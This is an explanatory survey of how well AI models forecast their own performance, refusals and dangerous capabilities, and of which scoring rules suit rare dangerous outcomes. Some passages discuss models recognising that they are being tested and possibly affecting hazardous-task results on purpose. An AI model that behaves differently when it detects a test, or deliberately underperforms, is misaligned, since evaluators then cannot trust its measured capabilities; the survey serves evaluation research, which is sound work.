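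Some models overestimate their own performance, while others underestimate it. *AgentTime* (2026) compares models' estimates of their own scores on a programming benchmark with their actual scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates had little relationship to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving itself more than 90% on runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. These numbers are estimates of a score, not probabilities of success, so the usual ECE calculation doesn't apply to them.

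*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate several aspects of their performance from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the most predictive type of rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 9 points higher for open-source ones, though picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence, and they could be useful for recalibration even though they are not probabilities.

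### Predicting refusals

Gondil tested how well four models predict their own refusals, with confidence rated from 1 to 5. The 300 requests, each in three wordings, ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 95.7% | 93.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
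| ECE | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| d′ | 3.25 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Share of predictions with confidence 5 | 85% | 65% | 87% | 79% |
| Correct when confidence is 5 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 76.3% |
| Correct when confidence is below 5 | 80% | 87% | 83% | 94% |

Gondil measures discrimination with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from research on human perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

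Here the hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing, and under standard assumptions a d′ of 3.29 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99.

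Llama's results show why discrimination and calibration need separate measures. Its d′ is as high as Claude's, but it predicted far too many refusals. Its predictions were correct 98.9% of the time on requests that it always or almost always refused, but only 68.7% of the time on requests that it reliably answered. It was also right more often when it was less confident.

Sonnet 4.5's low ECE depends on what probability a confidence rating of 5 represents. If a 5 means 100%, the model's predictions at that level were only 1.7 percentage points overconfident. If a 5 means 90%, they were 8.3 points underconfident, which alone would raise the ECE to at least 0.07.

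Discrimination was much worse on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For GPT-5.2, d′ was 1.78 on requests it reliably answered but 0.51 on those it usually answered. The size of this drop is hard to interpret because reliably answered requests produce few or no refusals from which to calculate a hit rate.

When a request has three wordings, "mixed" normally means that the model refused one or two of them. Always predicting the more common response to each mixed request would therefore be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 66% to 69% of the time on these requests, Llama 56% to 67%, and the Claude models 75% to 79%. Only the Claude models did clearly better than this baseline, although it has the advantage of knowing which response was more common.

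Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But with three wordings per request, the rate can normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the study was unlikely to find requests in that range.

Base rates also affect how to interpret the error rates. Sonnet 4 made more errors on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful" (20.7%) than on "borderline" ones (9.0%), but its predictions were more useful on the likely harmful requests. The models refused 57% of those, so always predicting a refusal would have been wrong 43% of the time. They refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests, so always predicting an answer would have been wrong far less often than Sonnet 4 was.

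The results also depend on the definition of a refusal. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changes. GPT-5.2 often declined part of a request and helped with the rest, whereas Llama usually either refused or complied.

### Questions about hazardous knowledge

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tests calibration on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It audits Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. These probabilities are not verbal statements of confidence, so the results may not apply to chat models.

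| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Wrong among answers given at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 85.2% | 0.036 | 0.855 | 3.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, reworded | 80.1% | 0.044 | 0.823 | 6.3% |
| WMDP-Chem | 73.0% | 0.057 | 0.824 | 5.6% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 63.4% | 0.033 | 0.774 | 7.5% |

Allowing for chance variation, a calibrated forecaster would be wrong at most 10% of the time in the last column, and Jev meets this standard on all four sets. Jev has its best ECE on the cyber questions, but its probabilities are worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on that set.

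The model's high-confidence answers were less reliable on a set of questions about biology papers, where 8 of the 21 answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong. Across all 6,020 questions in the audit, ECE was 0.034 and AUROC was 0.820, but these pooled figures make the model look better than it is because they combine easy and hard sets.

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also changed the order of the answer options. Jev changed its answer to 37.4% of the cyber questions across four orders, compared with 9.2% when they sent each question four times unchanged. A model's probabilities can therefore look well calibrated on average and still depend on an irrelevant detail of the question.

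WMDP tests what a model knows. It doesn't test whether the model could use that knowledge to complete a dangerous task, or whether it can recognise a dangerous request. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) comes closer to testing recognition. Jev had an ECE of 0.034 on WildGuardMix, a content moderation dataset, but 0.29 on SciDocs, a different kind of dataset, so its good calibration on one task didn't carry over to the other.

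Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied a similar problem in *CorrectGuard* with guardrails, the filters that block harmful requests. They trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct, then tested each model on a dataset it hadn't trained on. The estimates could still be useful for ranking decisions by reliability even when their calibration got worse. Someone choosing which decisions to send for human review could use the ranking, but could not rely on the probabilities to estimate how many decisions were wrong.

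Models' stated confidence that their own code is secure can be much less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) asked three models how likely their code was to be secure. ECE was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. These are older or smaller models, but a developer might ask the same question to decide which code to review.

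### Recognising tests

A model's behaviour in a safety test may be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

The study gives each transcript a number called P(eval), which is the share of up to five yes-or-no questions on which the model said that the transcript came from a test. P(eval) is not a probability stated by the model, though it looks like one. Li and colleagues measured how well it ranks transcripts, but not whether it is calibrated.

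A model can rank transcripts well and still have a strong tendency to answer "test". In one part of the study, six models judged transcripts that all came from real use, and their average P(eval) was about 0.5. Asking about tests may itself make a model more likely to suspect one. If this raises P(eval) equally for all transcripts, AUROC doesn't change, but the values become too high to use as probabilities.

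### Dangerous tasks and milestones

There is very little direct evidence on how well models predict their own dangerous capabilities. No published study appears to have asked models for their chance of completing a substantial set of hazardous tasks and then scored those probabilities for both calibration and discrimination. Barkan and colleagues suggest extending their experiments to such tasks, because a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that knows when it will fail is easier to misuse. The software studies may not be a good substitute, because a model may refuse a hazardous task or deliberately affect the result. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training models to predict their success could also change what they can do.

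The published evidence also lacks AI forecasts of when models will reach dangerous capabilities. The closest results concern ordinary benchmarks. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that language models can correctly order 77% to 80% of pairs of AI systems by their performance on a benchmark. They are less accurate on systems released after their training data end, but still more accurate than assuming that newer systems are stronger. This tests discrimination between systems, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict when a system will cross a particular threshold.

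*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a system would score above 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. The evidence it cited showed scores of only about 85%. This single error isn't enough to show whether the model's forecasts are calibrated.

Human forecasters have already underestimated how soon models would reach an important milestone in dangerous capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but a follow-up study found that models had already done it.

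Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, was 88%, but the actual result was 81%. They underestimated 2025 progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, partly because they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores.

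## Which score should an evaluator use when dangerous outcomes are rare?

The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank the same forecasters in different orders, and the disagreement can be large when events are rare. To choose between them, an evaluator needs to know what decision the probabilities are for. Suppose a safeguard costs C, and a dangerous event without the safeguard causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, leaving the safeguard off has an expected cost of pL. The safeguard is therefore worth its price when

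p > C/L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply it to AI answers that may be faulty. If a human review costs a fifth of the loss from releasing a fault, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. The model assumes that the safeguard always works. If the safeguard prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles, because review then saves only half of the expected loss.

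The table applies the rule to the four forecasters from the earlier example, which had 1,000 tasks and a base rate of 20%. Each task the model completes counts as a harm unless the evaluator has guarded against it. The table gives the average cost per task in units of L. An evaluator with perfect foresight would guard against only the 200 tasks that the model completes.

| C/L | Perfect foresight | Ideal | Base rate | Biased | Random certainty |
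|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

At a C/L of 0.1, the base-rate forecast of 20% is above the threshold for every task, so the evaluator guards them all at a cost of 0.10 each. With the ideal forecasts, the evaluator guards only the 200 easy tasks. Guarding them costs an average of 0.02 per task across the whole set, and losses from the 40 hard tasks that the model completes add 0.04, for a total of 0.06. The biased forecaster can also tell easy tasks from hard ones, but it states 20% for hard tasks that have a 5% chance of success. The evaluator therefore guards every task and does no better than with the base-rate forecast. At a C/L of 0.5, the same error doesn't change which tasks the evaluator guards, because 5% and 20%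 are both below the threshold.

At a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, where the loss is 100 times the cost of the safeguard, a forecast can save money only by giving some tasks a probability of loss below 1%. Even the ideal forecaster saves nothing at this ratio, because its lowest probability is 5%. False reassurance is also most expensive at this ratio, and trusting the random-certainty forecaster costs 16 times as much as guarding everything.

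*Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, measures a forecast's value as the saving compared with knowing only the climate, on a scale where perfect knowledge scores 1. The ideal forecaster's value is 0.5 at a C/L of 0.1 and 0.6 at a C/L of 0.5. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, value peaks where C/L equals the base rate. In this example the peak is 0.75. At that point, someone who knows only the base rate has no reason to prefer guarding everything to guarding nothing, so further information helps most.

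### Calibration first or information first?

In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) call calibration the most fundamental aspect of forecast skill, because nobody can make the best use of an uncalibrated forecast. The cost-loss model supports this view, since in the long run acting on an auto-calibrated forecast never costs more than acting on the base rate, whatever the threshold. Among cases given the same stated probability, that probability is the true frequency, so comparing it with C/L gives the cheapest action for that group. Someone who knows only the base rate must take the same action for every group. Acting on an uncalibrated forecast can cost more than acting on the base rate, as the biased forecaster shows at a C/L of 0.9.

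Fixed thresholds are risky when stated confidence is too high. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested gates that accept answers with confidence scores above 0.5. A gate based on one kind of self-reported score let through 91.0% of the incorrect answers. A gate based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own text let through 44.4% of them and still accepted 87.1% of the correct answers.

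The opposing view is that information matters most, because an evaluator with past outcomes can correct the probabilities later. If the evaluator learns that events the biased forecaster puts at 20% happen 5% of the time, the cost at a C/L of 0.1 falls from 0.10 to 0.06. No correction would improve the base-rate forecast. The evaluator could get the same result without changing the probabilities by acting only on the biased forecaster's 95% statements.

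*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) chooses thresholds in this way for educational assessment. A small model makes 2,100 scoring decisions, stating its confidence in each, and a larger model takes over when that confidence is below a threshold. The study tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeps the cheapest one that scores almost as well as the large model alone. Only the order of the confidence statements affects the result. The method didn't work for one small model, Gemini Lite, because no threshold came close to the large model's accuracy.

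Ranking the cases correctly is also enough when the number of safeguards is fixed. If staff can read only 50 transcripts a day, they need the 50 riskiest, whatever probabilities the forecaster assigns. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend ranking measures such as AUROC for decisions of this kind, and proper scores when each decision is made independently and the threshold is uncertain.

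Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, provide a test of both positions. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) supposes that a user accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns nothing. At a t of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses 9. Averaging over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives a model that states confidence s

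- s, if the answer is right;
- s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong.

Wu and colleagues recalibrated five models' stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows the score a forecaster would get by always stating that accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS, base-rate forecast |
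|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 0.89 | 0.04 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.64 | 0.06 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 19.6% | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.68 | 0.02 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.84 | 0.02 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Before recalibration, a user would have done far better to ignore all of these models. Recalibration removed the harm but left almost no benefit. Llama scored 0.024 after recalibration, compared with about 0.19 if its stated confidence had identified exactly which of its answers were right.

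Calibration protects the user from harm, but the benefit of using a forecast comes from the information in it. If the evaluator has enough outcomes from similar questions to fit a correction, the more informative forecaster is the better choice, even if its raw probabilities are badly off. Because dangerous events are rare, there may be too few to fit a correction. In that case, it is safer to act on a calibrated but less informative forecast than on an informative one whose errors nobody can measure.

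### Every proper score is a mixture of thresholds

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a common complaint that different scores show different amounts of skill in probability forecasts. Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) explains why. His method covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions, and shows that each rule amounts to a particular mixture of such choices. Schervish also objects to comparing forecasters by calibration, because calibration is a long-run property and evaluators have only a finite record.

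Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write the basic ingredient as an elementary score with a threshold θ:

- θ, if the stated probability is above θ and the event does not happen;
- 1 − θ, if the stated probability is θ or less and the event happens;
- 0 otherwise.

This is the avoidable cost in the cost-loss model, in units of L, with θ as C/L. An unnecessary safeguard wastes θ. An unguarded event costs 1, when someone with foresight would have paid θ. Any proper score is a weighted total of these costs over all thresholds:

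S(p, y) = ∫ w(θ) S_θ(p, y) dθ,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (A rule can also put all its weight on a single threshold.)

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, w = 2. If a forecaster states p and the event doesn't happen, safeguards are wasted only at thresholds below p, and the waste totals 2∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = p². If the event happens, the same calculation gives (1 − p)². In the example, the random-certainty forecaster has an avoidable loss of 0.16 at every threshold, so its Brier score is twice that, or 0.32.

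The logarithmic score uses w(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than on those near 0.5. It gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% slightly more total weight than those between 10% and 50%, while the Brier score gives the lower range less than a fortieth of the weight of the higher one.

Accuracy only measures whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed event. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Over half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used proper scores. Accuracy can hide large differences between forecasts. Tammet and colleagues consider two sources that give a claim probabilities of 30% and 80%. The correct combined probability could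 be 55% or 86%, depending on how the sources are related, but a 50% threshold leads to the same decision either way.

The AUROC can also be written as an average over thresholds. Flores and colleagues point out that the weights in this average come from the model's own scores, a problem the statistician David Hand identified in 2009. The AUROC may therefore weight false alarms more heavily, relative to missed events, for one model than for another.

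BAS belongs to the same family, with weights of 1/(1 − θ). Schervish's result derives both the Brier and logarithmic scores from decisions, although Wu and colleagues say they lack such a derivation. BAS differs in its emphasis on high thresholds, where users want near certainty before they rely on an answer. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and ranked their answers about equally well. But their BAS values differed (−2.97 and −1.26) because Llama made more of its errors at close to 100% confidence.

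The choice of weights doesn't matter when one forecaster's average elementary score is at or below another's at every threshold, because that forecaster is then at least as good on every proper score. Ehm and colleagues check this by plotting the average elementary score against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. The ideal forecaster is at least as good as the base-rate forecaster at every threshold. The biased forecaster beats the base-rate forecaster between 20% and 80% but does worse between 80% and 95%, so the evaluator has to decide which thresholds matter.

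### What rarity does to the scores

Suppose a model completes 100 of 10,000 hazardous tasks, so the base rate is 1%. One forecaster always states 1% and another always states 0%. A third, the flagging forecaster, flags 1,000 tasks that include 80 of the 100 successes. It states 8% for the flagged tasks and 0.22% for the rest, which matches the success rate in each group. A fourth, the inflated forecaster, flags the same tasks but states 40% for them and 5% for the rest. The loss is 200 times the cost of the safeguard, so C/L is 0.005.

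| | Always 1% | Always 0% | Flagging | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0094 | 0.0217 |
| Brier skill | 0% | −1% | 5.5% | −119% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.056 | infinite | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0123 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cost for all tasks, in units of L | 50 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
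| Cost after recalibration | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The Brier score barely separates the forecaster who always states 1% from the one who denies any risk, although trusting the second leads to twice the loss. Their forecasts lead to different decisions only at thresholds below 1%, which carry 1% of the score's weight. The Brier score also ranks the forecaster who denies any risk above the inflated one, whose probabilities are too high but would lead the evaluator to guard every task, so an evaluator who relied on it would reward a model for dismissing rare dangers.

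The flagging forecaster halves the cost, yet its skill is only 5.5% on the Brier score, compared with 25% on the logarithmic score. A low Brier skill on rare events therefore doesn't show that a forecast is useless.

The logarithmic score has the opposite weakness, since the average becomes infinite if even one event happens that the forecaster called impossible. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, show this with forecasts of solar flares. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but an infinite logarithmic score against Trinity's 0.587. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because it makes calling an improbable event impossible "an unforgivable sin". Selten also thought it gave too much weight to small differences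 between small probabilities.

The second objection is weak for dangerous events. When the loss is 200 times the cost of the safeguard, the difference between 0.1% and 1% determines whether the safeguard is worth adding. Selten's complaint about zeros is more serious for language models, whose "0%" may only stand for "very unlikely". *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) relates the score to the returns from bets made in proportion to the stated probabilities. A gambler who bets nothing on an event because its stated probability is zero loses everything if it happens. That penalty may be fair for an irreversible disaster, but it is harsh if the model was only rounding a small probability down to zero.

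Evaluators can avoid infinite scores by setting a lowest allowed probability (a floor) and a highest. Tammet and colleagues use one in a million and 999,999 in a million in their simulations. The forecaster who always states 0% scores 0.14 with a floor of one in a million and 0.07 with a floor of one in a thousand. Because the floor affects the score, evaluators should choose it before they see any forecasts and tell the forecaster what it is.

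Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that a skill score can be improper even when the score behind it is proper, so a forecaster might improve its expected skill by misstating its beliefs. This can happen because the skill score divides by the reference forecast's score, which also depends on the outcomes. If the reference forecast is the observed base rate and none of the events in a small test happen, the reference's Brier score is 0 and the skill score is undefined. Fixing the reference probability in advance from earlier tests avoids the division by zero. For ranking forecasters on the same questions, the plain average score is safer.

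### Weighting the thresholds that matter

An evaluator who knows roughly what C/L is can ignore irrelevant thresholds. In 2017 Assel and co-authors criticised the Brier score on these grounds, because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider. They preferred net benefit, a measure of the gain from acting at one particular threshold. Flores and colleagues keep the Brier score but restrict it to thresholds between a and b. To calculate it, the evaluator moves any probability below a up to a and any above b down to b. The average avoidable cost over the range is then, up to a constant factor,

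[average of (clipped probability − y)² − average of (clipped y − y)²] ÷ (b − a).

The subtracted term is the score of someone with perfect foresight, treated in the same way.

For the 10,000 hazardous tasks, a range of 0.1% to 1% gives an average avoidable cost of 24L for the flagging forecaster, 54L for both the inflated forecaster and the one who always states 1%, and 99L for the one who always states 0%. This ranking now fits the evaluator's decision about what to guard. The inflated forecaster ties with the one who always states 1% because both lead the evaluator to guard everything.

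Flores and colleagues tried the method on breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of either 1.66% or 3%, depending on the guideline. Three models each had a Brier score of 0.0263 over all thresholds, while a fourth, trained with a threshold of 2% in mind, scored worse, at 0.0415. But the fourth was best for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, with a restricted score of 0.000545 against 0.000662 for the others. The result also held for slightly different ranges. Someone choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that was most useful for prescribing the drug.

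The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, because two probabilities on the same side of the range get the same score for the same outcome. With a range of 0.1% to 1%, for example, a model could state 2% or 90% for a task and score the same. That is fine for a single decision about a safeguard, but not if someone later uses the same probabilities to decide whether to shut a system down. An evaluator could also choose a range that favors a particular model, so the range should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

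### The forecaster's dilemma

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A trial court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2008, journalists attributed superior foresight to the economists who had predicted it. Neither the trial court nor the journalists took account of warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

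Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect with 10,000 outcomes. The perfect forecaster knows everything knowable in advance, and the unconditional forecaster always states the long-run distribution. The extremist has the perfect forecaster's information but adds 2.5 to every forecast, although outcomes rarely go above 2. The scores use the CRPS, the version of the Brier score for forecasts of quantities.

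| | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but it scores best when only extreme outcomes are counted. This problem is greatest when events are hard to predict. When outcomes were more predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases.

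The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. In the example with a base rate of 20%, suppose an evaluator scores only the 200 tasks that the model completed. The ideal forecaster then gets a Brier score of 0.21, and the biased forecaster gets a better score of 0.13. A forecaster who states 100% for every task gets a perfect 0. An evaluator would make the same mistake by starting from a list of AI incidents and checking which monitor gave the highest warning, or by reporting only the share of dangerous events a monitor caught.

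Giving extra weight to the cases where disaster struck is a milder form of the same error. If an evaluator multiplies the penalty by k whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by stating

kq/(kq + 1 − q).

With k at 100, someone who believes the risk is 1% does best by stating about 50%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive to exaggerate when forecasts are evaluated only after extreme events, since the forecaster isn't penalized if the event doesn't happen and benefits greatly, in personal terms, if it does.

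The solution is to weight thresholds instead of outcomes. The last column of the table scores every case but counts only the thresholds in the upper tail, and the extremist again scores worst. Evaluators can also safely group cases by what the forecaster stated. For example, they can check how many of the tasks given more than a 10% chance the model completed, because this comparison does not penalize a calibrated forecaster.

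Weighting thresholds does not necessarily make it easier to tell two forecasters apart. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with a slightly wrong one, and varied how far into the tail the weighted scores were focused. When the focus was on the most extreme outcomes, a test based on the unweighted logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests based on the weighted scores. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares their likelihoods on all the data. A test based on the logarithmic score does nearly that. Threshold weighting makes a score fit the decision, but evaluators may still want the unweighted score as evidence that one forecaster is better.

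### What to report

Because each score can miss something important, evaluators should publish several results, all from the same complete set of questions.

Among proper scores, the logarithmic score with a stated floor is a better main score than Brier when dangerous outcomes are rare. The Brier score is still worth including because it is never infinite and makes comparison with other studies easier.

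Evaluators should compare a model's Brier score with the score from always stating the base rate. If 1% of outcomes are dangerous, always stating 1% scores 0.0099, so a model that scores 0.0100 did slightly worse, even though its score looks excellent on its own. Evaluators should also say whether the reference probability, here 1%, came from the test itself or from earlier data.

A **reliability diagram** plots how often the event happened against the stated probability. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen note that a single score can hide the direction of a bias, and for safety it matters whether a model understates or overstates its risks. To avoid choosing bins, Dimitriadis and colleagues sort the cases by stated probability and merge neighbours until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. When events are rare, a logarithmic axis makes 0.1% and 1% easier to tell apart.

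Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate resolution with the same merging procedure and plot it against miscalibration for many forecasters, with the base-rate forecast at zero on both axes. The plot separates an informative forecaster that needs recalibration from a calibrated but uninformative one, even if their scores are equal. On the 10,000 hazardous tasks, it would show that the inflated forecaster is worth correcting.

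An evaluator should report the forecast's cost at the threshold in use, along with the cost of guarding everything and of guarding nothing, because a forecast that beats neither is no use for that decision. If the threshold is uncertain, the evaluator can use a Murphy diagram, which shows the avoidable cost at every threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) marks the relevant thresholds on the diagram, which are 9.5% and 29.5% for its thunderstorm forecasts.

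The simple model may oversimplify the costs. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* allows for losses that build on one another and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. With these assumptions, the conclusions often differed from those based on forecasting skill alone. False alarms from an AI safeguard could similarly lead staff to ignore its later alarms, in which case each false alarm would cost more than the C in the formula.

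## Can a model pass a calibration test without knowing anything?

A forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the events, even their base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves this by treating forecasting as a game against nature. Nature picks the outcomes, the forecaster states probabilities, and the forecaster wins if the observed frequencies end up arbitrarily close to those probabilities.

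If a forecaster follows a deterministic rule, an adversary who knows the rule and controls the outcome can make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The adversary makes the event happen whenever the rule gives a probability below 50% and prevents it otherwise. A forecaster who randomizes can avoid this, because the adversary knows the method but not the next random draw.

### Calibration against any outcomes

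Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short procedure. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, say ten, and state only their midpoints: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Keep a record of how often the event has followed each forecast, and choose the next forecast as follows:

- If the observed frequency for some midpoint lies inside its own interval, state that midpoint. One that the forecaster has never used counts as correct.
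- Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints where the event has happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Choose between them at random.

Such a pair always exists if no midpoint is correct. The event can't have happened too rarely after forecasts of 5%, because a frequency can't be below zero, and it can't have happened too often after forecasts of 95%, because a frequency can't be above 100%. The errors at the two ends therefore have opposite directions, so the direction must switch between some two neighboring midpoints.

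Suppose the pair is 35% and 45%, whose intervals meet at 40%. If the event happens, it worsens the record for 35% or improves the record for 45%, depending on which one the forecaster stated. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster picks each number with a probability proportional to the other one's accumulated error, so the expected harm and benefit balance whether or not the event happens. The total error then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average error shrinks. With ten intervals, the average calibration error works out to at most 15 points after 1,000 forecasts and 6 points after 100,000. In both cases, five of the points come from the width of the intervals, and narrower intervals would reduce that part.

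This forecaster learns little beyond the base rate. If hazardous tasks arrive in random order and the model completes 20% of them, it will complete about 20% of the tasks given any frequently used forecast. The forecasts must therefore settle near 20% to be calibrated. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a more general proof. Suppose nature had to announce in advance how it would generate the outcomes. The forecaster could then calculate each true probability, round it to the nearest midpoint and be calibrated. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that a player who randomizes can do as well without the announcement as with it. Some randomized strategy must therefore be calibrated against every sequence.

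Stricter checks don't solve the problem. If the outcomes repeat the pattern no, no, yes, yes, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall and on odd and even days separately. An evaluator could detect the flaw by checking only days that follow two "no" outcomes, when the event always happens. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that some forecasting procedure stays calibrated on every check of this kind that a computer could run.

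### Tests that accept the truth

Other tests of forecasts share this weakness. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considers any rule that takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. Suppose the rule has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who doesn't know them can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

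The theorem assumes that the test gives a result after a finite number of forecasts and uses only the forecasts and outcomes. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the test, sees each outcome before making the next forecast, can randomize, and has unlimited computing power. Keeping the test secret isn't enough to stop a forecaster who knows nothing from passing, as Foster and Vohra explain, because the forecaster can treat the secret test as a random choice among known tests.

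A test with a single task shows why the result holds. If the test failed a forecast of 50% after either outcome, it would fail a truthful forecaster half the time when the true probability is 50%. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by stating 50%. A longer test can fail someone who always states 50% when only 20% of tasks succeed, but the minimax argument still applies. For any process that generates the outcomes, stating the true probabilities passes the test, so some randomized strategy passes whatever the process is. Shmaya extended the result to tests that need not reach a verdict in finite time, which covers practically any test anyone could define.

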